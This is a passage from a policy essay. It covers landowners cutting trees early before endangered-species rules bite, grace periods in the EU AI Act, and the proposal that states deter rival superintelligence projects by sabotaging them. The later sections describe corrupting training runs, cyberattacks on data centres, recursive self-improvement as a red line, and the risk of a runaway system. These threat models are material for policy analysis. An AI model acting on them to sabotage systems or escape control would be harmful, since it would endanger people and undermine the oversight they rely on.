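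With no colonies within 15 miles, an owner had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during those six years. With 171 colonies, the average where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9 percent, an increase of 6.8 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners near few. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes. For example, if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

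They estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills, the area with the most birds, removed enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there held only 84 colonies in the early 1980s. But they can't tell whether the law did more harm than good, because nobody knows how many of the protected trees the owners would have felled without it.

The effect is moderate and the statistics aren't overwhelming. The number of colonies within five miles had no significant effect, perhaps because the law already stopped some owners that close to colonies from cutting. Some of the other estimates are significant at the 5 percent level only under the more lenient one-sided test. The study also compares different places, so something else about the land near woodpeckers could explain part of the result.

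Other researchers have found the same pattern. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* found that owners near known or perceived woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees, and to clear the whole stand. Byl's *Toward More Effective Endangered Species Regulation* (2015) estimated that nearby woodpeckers made owners 25 percent more likely to harvest mature pines.

Later evidence also suggests that governments can reduce the rush. From 1992, officials asked owners to protect about half as much old pine per colony as before. In 1995 they introduced a "safe harbour" programme, in which an owner who protects an agreed number of birds faces no further restrictions if more arrive. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), a draft paper, examined a survey of 530 owners covering 1993 to 1997 and found little sign of early cutting. Softer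 rules may be the reason, but the survey also had less information about the timber, so the study could have missed an effect. *Perverse Incentives and Safe Harbors in the Endangered Species Act* (Byl, 2019) found that joining the programme was associated with a 7 to 13 percentage point drop in harvesting. However, owners chose whether to join, so those who did may have been less eager to cut anyway, and the study's comparison methods can only partly rule this out.

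Repealing a restriction removes both the reason to hurry and the protection. In 2026 federal regulators narrowed their definition of harm. The environmental lawyer Deborah Sivas told Stanford University (2026) that the change had in essence "opened the door" to destroying suitable habitat without a permit.

The woodpecker rule already existed and might later apply to an owner's land, so the owner was in a similar position to a developer approaching a capability threshold. A newly announced AI law is more like a wetlands case from 1999. After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year. Lueck and Michael took that figure from a newspaper, so it is less reliable than their own results.

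### Grace periods for existing models

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives companies until 2 August 2027 to make a general-purpose model comply if they put it on the European market before 2 August 2025. Models released after the cutoff had to comply immediately, but the European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. Releasing a model before the cutoff therefore gained a developer only one extra year without the risk of a fine.

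Developers of older models also get a more lasting concession. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that they don't have to retrain these models to comply if retraining is impossible, or if recovering the training data would be disproportionately difficult. They must disclose and justify such cases.

There is no good public evidence that the August 2025 cutoff changed the release date of any model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late for the grace period, so it apparently didn't think the grace period was worth rushing for. Other companies may have hurried, but showing that would require their original release plans, which they rarely publish. The evidence that other deadlines have sped up AI releases is no better. European rules have delayed some products, as when Apple withheld new AI features from EU users in 2024 and blamed competition law, but that law was already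 in force, so the case doesn't show whether an approaching deadline speeds up releases.

The effect may be weak because frontier developers replace their models quickly. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for only 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, so a two-year exemption would have outlasted it. An exemption is worth more for a product that stays in use for a decade.

The EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, offer a larger reward for releasing a system early. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company lawfully places even one unit on the market before the rules start, later units of the same model also qualify for the exemption, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary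 by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave companies another 16 months to launch exempt systems. The EU had a respectable reason for the delay, because companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that didn't yet exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers have since updated, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published one relevant standard in October 2026. The late standards justify postponing the rules, but they don't by themselves justify exempting whatever a company launches in the meantime.

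The EU was stricter about marking AI-generated content. Providers with systems already on the market in August 2026 had only four months, until 2 December 2026, to comply.

### Rules that leave less to gain from a rush

The simplest remedy is to cover existing models and give their developers a few months to adapt. A company that rushes out a release then gains only those months. Lawmakers can also place duties on the company instead of the model. California's largest developers must follow their safety frameworks and report incidents regardless of how old their models are, so an early launch exempts them only from the report due on a new release.

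If lawmakers want to exempt older models, they can set the cutoff at the date they announce the proposal. Tax authorities often do this when they close a loophole, because taxpayers would otherwise use it heavily while the bill was pending. A company could fairly object to a fine for a release that was legal at the time, but it would have a weaker objection to a duty to test a model it is still selling.

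Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so if a developer does it a week before a ban, extending the ban to existing models won't help. A government could instead temporarily freeze releases while it writes the permanent rule, as cities sometimes freeze building permits before they change their zoning. The freeze should be narrow and expire automatically, because it would also delay harmless releases. The government would need the legal authority to impose it before announcing anything.

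A shorter gap between announcement and enforcement leaves developers less time to finish a model before the rules apply. The 18-month wait before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures take effect would let a developer plan a release ahead of them, although the draft's emergency power could cover the worst cases. Small companies need time to prepare, so a legislature might give them longer while holding the largest developers to an early date.

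A government can also make compliance less costly. In the 1990s survey, owners who sold pine needles as garden mulch showed no sign of cutting trees early near woodpeckers, because the open forest the birds prefer is also good for gathering needles. Similarly, a developer that could keep earning money from a model during a review would have less reason to release it before the review became compulsory.

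### How a company's move becomes a state's

A government that accepts its own developer's fait accompli may present one to its rivals. When Bismarck accepted the treaties of Carl Peters, a private adventurer, Peters's claims became German claims that Britain had to deal with. Suppose a company secretly uses a model to speed up its research, and its government finds out late and lets it continue. If the armed forces then adopt the results, a rival state sees a sudden military advantage and cannot know that nobody in the government planned it.

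The rival must then decide whether to accept the change or try to undo it, and it can't take the company to court. More than a third of initial land grabs led to war. Talks might not help either, because the rival would fear that the leading state was using the time to extend its lead, which is the commitment problem in Tarar's model.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with AI far more capable than humans could dominate all others, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the paper's view, the leading AI powers are already in this position.

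The proposal has three steps:

1. **Detection.** Intelligence agencies watch a rival's AI projects by hacking, by recruiting insiders and by observing data centres.
2. **Threat.** States make clear which projects they would not tolerate and how their response would escalate, so that no one mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.
3. **Response.** A state begins with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It can move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to physical strikes. The authors recommend building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

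This is mainly deterrence by denial. A state has little reason to spend billions on a bid for dominance that it expects saboteurs to ruin.

### Can states see the line and hold it?

Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that states could agree on when to act, because AI improves gradually, whereas a missile launch is a distinct event. The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human help and improve their successors. But this also happens gradually. Anthropic's figure for automated research, for example, has risen quickly, but there is no particular level at which sabotage is obviously warranted.

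Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without a perfectly sharp line. That is plausible for a cautious government, which would stay well short of an unclear line. But a government that feared falling behind might test how far it could go, as Schelling's child did in the water.

Rivals may also fail to see progress at all, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to reveal much of what rivals would otherwise miss, because AI companies' security is weak relative to a major state's capabilities. Research from 2026 partly supports each side. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithms behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with the equivalent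 of fewer than eight high-end AI chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer needs far more computing power to confirm them. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and a rival could notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. This clue would be less useful once AI did most of the research. Better security at AI companies would protect models from theft, but it would also hide from rivals the evidence that a project was harmless.

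A state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread its computing power over many sites or move it underground. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. *The Closing Window* notes that most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but that states anticipating a ban might stockpile chips. A threat to destroy data centres could cause the same kind of pre-emption as the woodpecker rule. The range of methods in the proposal partly addresses this, because a spy who corrupts the training code doesn't have to find every building.

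Dispersal also forces a rival to act early, when the evidence is weakest. A finished model can run on a few chips, so a rival that waits until training ends may find nothing worth striking.

### The risk of war

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, so peace lasts as long as nobody attacks. A state using sabotage has to act before its rival has attacked anyone, based on an intelligence estimate.

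Such estimates can produce many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies correctly flag 80 percent of those and wrongly flag 20 percent of the rest. They would flag 8 dangerous projects and 18 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the targets would be harmless. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret military programmes points to the same danger.

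Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid drove Iraq to begin a more determined weapons programme in secret. An attack on an AI project could likewise delay it by a few months and convince its owner to hide the next one better.

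The paper argues that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses it, so setting out the steps in advance is safer than improvising in a crisis. It also describes an unrestrained race as more dangerous. This is a good argument for hotlines, agreed limits and data centres away from cities, but a weaker one for threatening attacks, because a threat can lead a rival to speed up or hide its work. Nobody has tested the proposal in a crisis over AI, so the case on both sides rests on analogies.

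Inspection could give states some of the same assurance with less danger. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical limit on how much data can pass between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the limit without reading the operator's code. *The Closing Window* adds that if rivals trusted no form of monitoring, states could switch off their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the AI services that ran on those chips.

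### Deterring a developer without alarming a rival

A domestic regulator can avoid much of this danger because it doesn't have to threaten another country. It can stop its own developer with a court order, which a rival state has reason to welcome. The remaining risk comes mainly from what the rest of the government does with an unapproved system. If the armed forces start using it before the review ends, its deployment becomes harder to reverse at home, and the system looks like a weapon to other countries. A rule against military use of any model still under review, except for testing, would address both problems.

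Officials also affect how rivals interpret a decision. A government that excuses a breach by saying the country must win the AI race gives foreign intelligence agencies a reason to treat the company as part of a bid for dominance. Publishing the grounds for any waiver and its limits would be safer. When a regulator suspends a dangerous internal deployment, the government could also tell its main rivals, without revealing how the model works. This would help most after an accident, when a rival might otherwise mistake a runaway system for a deliberate attack.

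At home, the regulator can consult on the details of a rule for as long as it needs if it has already fixed which models the rule will cover. Companies could then argue openly about tests and deadlines, but launching a model during the consultation would not exempt it.
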